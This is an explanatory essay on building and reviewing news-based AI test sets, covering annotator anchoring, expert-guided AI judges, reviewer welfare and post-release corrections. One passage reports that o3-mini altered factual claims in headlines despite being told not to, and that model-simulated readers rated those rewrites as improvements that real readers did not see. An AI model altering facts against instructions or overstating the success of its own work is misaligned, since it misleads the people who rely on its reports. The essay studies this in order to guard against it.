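Small panels are rarely diverse. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Cascading Large Language Models for Salient Event Graph Generation*, used three annotators to mark the main events in 100 New York Times articles. Two were men from the UK and one was a woman from Canada, and all three identified as white. This may have mattered little for identifying events. But a similar panel screening questions about terrorism for prejudice against Arabs would probably lack the people best placed to notice it.

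Some biases are also hard to see by reading. Makers of school exams look for questions on which equally able students from different groups score differently. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) notes that people who read those questions often can't find a clear reason for the gap. It also warns that its automatic detector was trained on carefully reviewed, human-written questions, so the detector may miss bias in AI-generated questions that would be obvious to a person.

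### How a model's explanation changes people's minds

A developer may want to show reviewers a model's verdict on each item to help them decide. Wang and colleagues tested how such help affects judgements of political slant. In August 2024 they recruited 124 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant read three short extracts on the same story, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, without being told which outlet was which. The study used 60 articles and collected 372 judgements.

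Participants first labelled an extract left, centre or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw GPT-4o's label and explanation, and answered again. Half received a one-sentence explanation and half received three points. The table compares their answers with each other, with GPT-4o and with an independent rating of the outlet:

| | Before seeing GPT-4o's answer | After |
|---|---|---|
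| Average confidence | 5.29 | 5.75 |
| Agreement with GPT-4o | 61% | 72% |
| Match with the outlet's rating, all extracts | 47% | 47% |
| Match when GPT-4o's label also matched | 68% | 76% |
| Match when GPT-4o's label did not match | 26% | 18% |

The help made people more confident but no more accurate by this measure. Their confidence rose by almost the same amount whether or not GPT-4o's label matched the outlet's rating. People who saw the longer explanation changed 20% of their answers, while those who saw the shorter one changed 7.5%.

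Only 51 answers changed, so the estimated difference between long and short explanations is imprecise. Some of the extra confidence may have come from reading the extracts twice, since no group reread them without GPT-4o's answer. The outlet's rating is an imperfect standard, because a left-leaning outlet can publish a neutral report. But two trained researchers matched the ratings on 90% and 82% of the same articles, so the participants' low score can't be due only to bad ratings. Training reviewers may help more than giving them a model's opinion.

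A larger experiment on other subjective labelling tasks had similar results. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 people. Those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. The model's F1 on some labels was as much as 0.56 higher when it was scored against these people's answers than against the answers of people who saw no suggestions.

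If reviewers see a harm filter's verdicts before giving their own, they will tend to agree with them, and the filter's measured precision and recall will be too high. The simplest protection is to mix flagged and unflagged items in one queue, hide the flags, and reveal the filter's reasons only after reviewers have recorded their verdicts.

### Why a generator shouldn't approve its own work

Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, give a reason not to let a model fix a slanted item and confirm that the fix worked, though this would also save reviewers' time. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel, to make them seem fairer to conservatives. They then compared the reactions of real readers with those of simulated readers, each a language model given a real participant's age, gender, race and attitudes.

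In the first experiment, o3-mini replaced emotional words with milder ones. In a headline describing a Trump order, an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act became "criticism", and a "license to discriminate" became "a permission to discriminate". The 176 conservative participants rated the rewritten headlines as no less biased and no more trustworthy than the originals, but the simulated readers reported clear improvements on both measures. Five other models, including GPT-5, also predicted improvements that the real readers didn't report.

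In the second experiment, o3-mini was allowed to rephrase whole sentences in a style meant for conservatives. It called the order a "stance" that people "viewed as permitting discrimination". The 176 conservatives who read this version saw bias fall by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale, and the 172 liberals didn't react against it. But the simulated conservatives saw a fall of 0.96 points, and three of the six models wrongly predicted that the changes would put liberals off.

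The rewriting may have changed the headlines' factual claims as well as their tone. Feroz and Kunst asked separate groups of conservatives to compare the old and new headlines side by side. The participants reported a change in the factual claims in 24% of comparisons for the first version and 38% for the second, although o3-mini had been told not to make such changes. In a test question, a changed fact could make the official answer wrong.

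The experiments used opinion headlines, so the error may be larger or smaller for news questions. Still, they show that a model can rate its own correction a success when the intended readers notice no difference. A person should approve the rewritten item, or at least a different model whose verdicts the developer has compared with people's. Without that comparison, a different model is weak protection, since all six models in the study made the same kind of mistake.

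### Extending expert judgement with AI judges

Experts can't read everything, but they can write rules for a model to apply and then check how well it applies them. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, used this method to assess chatbots' answers about the news. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, and *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) gives fuller results.

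The process has four steps:

1. Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals explain in interviews how they judge an answer. Staff turn their reasoning into written rules.
2. Subject specialists apply the rules independently. Where they disagree, the team clarifies the rules, and a senior expert settles the label.
3. Engineers adjust the instructions of an AI judge until its verdicts come close to the experts' labels. The rules themselves no longer change at this stage.
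4. The team tests the judge on examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

The table shows the experts' agreement with one another on those final examples, and the judge's F1 against their final labels.

| Judgement | Agreement between experts | AI judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| What type of source an answer cites | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Whether a state controls the outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Whether a factual claim is true | 0.39 | 0.75 |
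| Whether an answer is politically neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Which way a slanted answer leans | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The experts agreed more about neutrality than about facts. Wilde and colleagues found that most factual disputes were about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" had criticised the UN Security Council. The neutrality rules were more detailed than the factual ones and included a flowchart for different kinds of question. This suggests clear rules can make even a subjective judgement fairly consistent.

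Consistent judgements can still be unfair. NewsBench's rules classify Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC, and other experts might classify them differently. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that a different panel might produce different labels, and that a single final label hides disagreement.

They also compared their expert-guided source judge with two AI coding agents that wrote their own rules without expert labels. The judge's agreement with the experts on spotting bad sources was 0.79, while the agents scored 0.30 and 0.03. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the agents had to guess what the experts would count as a bad source. A fairer test would be to give an ordinary model the finished rules and measure how much the later adjustments add.

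A test maker could use the same process to build a judge for harmful items, but it would need its own rules and labels, because Forum AI's judges rate chatbot answers. The preparation would take a long time, as Forum AI spent several hundred hours on interviews across all its subjects. But once built, a judge could check every item every day, and experts could concentrate on the items where its ratings differ from those of ordinary reviewers.

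Those cases deserve attention because human reviewers aren't always right. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that NewsBench's judge had labeled false and the experts had labeled true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was at least doubtful.

### The people who read violent news

Reviewers of violent news risk the vicarious trauma that Kirk and colleagues describe. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about the mental health of safety and moderation workers.

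To avoid harming people with past trauma, Tan and colleagues warned annotators in the recruitment notice that the articles covered sport, politics, crime and business, and might describe violent events such as terrorist attacks and war. The warning was justified, since the newspaper had indexed 21 of the 100 articles under terrorism and 17 under bombs and explosives. The annotators earned £8 an hour.

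A content warning lets people decline the work, but it doesn't protect those who accept. It may also narrow the panel, because refugees and survivors of violence have more reason to decline. They may also be the best judges of questions about people like them. Reviewers who accept should be able to skip any item without losing pay.

A reviewer who reads only flagged items sees the worst of the day's news for the whole shift. Developers can spread out the graphic material by mixing in unflagged items, which also keeps reviewers from knowing which items the filter flagged. Reviewers can often judge a question about a massacre from the question and a short passage, without reading the full report.

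### Correcting a test after release

Some problems emerge only after a test set is published. A court may acquit someone whom a question describes as a suspect, or a neighbour may recognise a victim from an address. The people affected are often the first to know, so a test needs a contact address that they can find and use without technical knowledge. This costs little to run, but it catches problems only after publication.

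When the developer removes a harmful question in a new version, the notice should give the question's number and the general reason for removing it, but not its wording, because quoting it would repeat the harm. The developer should also search earlier test sets for questions with the same fault. Others will keep using copies of the old version they have already downloaded, so scores from both versions may circulate.

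Removing a few questions barely affects scores. Suppose a model answers 1,400 of 2,000 questions correctly, for a score of 70%. If the developer removes five questions, the score will be between 69.9% and 70.2%, depending on which of them the model had answered correctly. That change could still reverse the order of two models with nearly equal scores. If the developer removes 100 questions, the score could be anywhere from 68.4% to 73.7%.

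Developers can avoid most of this problem by keeping each model's result on every question. If they remove a question, they can recalculate the old scores on the remaining ones without running the models again. Replacing a question is less convenient, because every model would have to answer the new one.

Scores from different days are harder to compare because the questions change. Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of their test fixed and refresh the rest, and in NewsBench 2,063 of the 3,135 prompts stay the same. A daily news quiz could likewise report one score for a fixed core and another for the new questions. Since a harmful item in the core would return every day, people should read the whole core before its first use. Reading 1,300 core items once, at 90 seconds each, would take about 33 hours.

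A fixed core also gives models time to learn the answers. Forum AI keeps its test sets private to stop companies from tuning their models to the prompts. But when questions are private, people can't see them to complain about them. A developer could let an independent reviewer search a private core on behalf of anyone who asks whether it mentions them.
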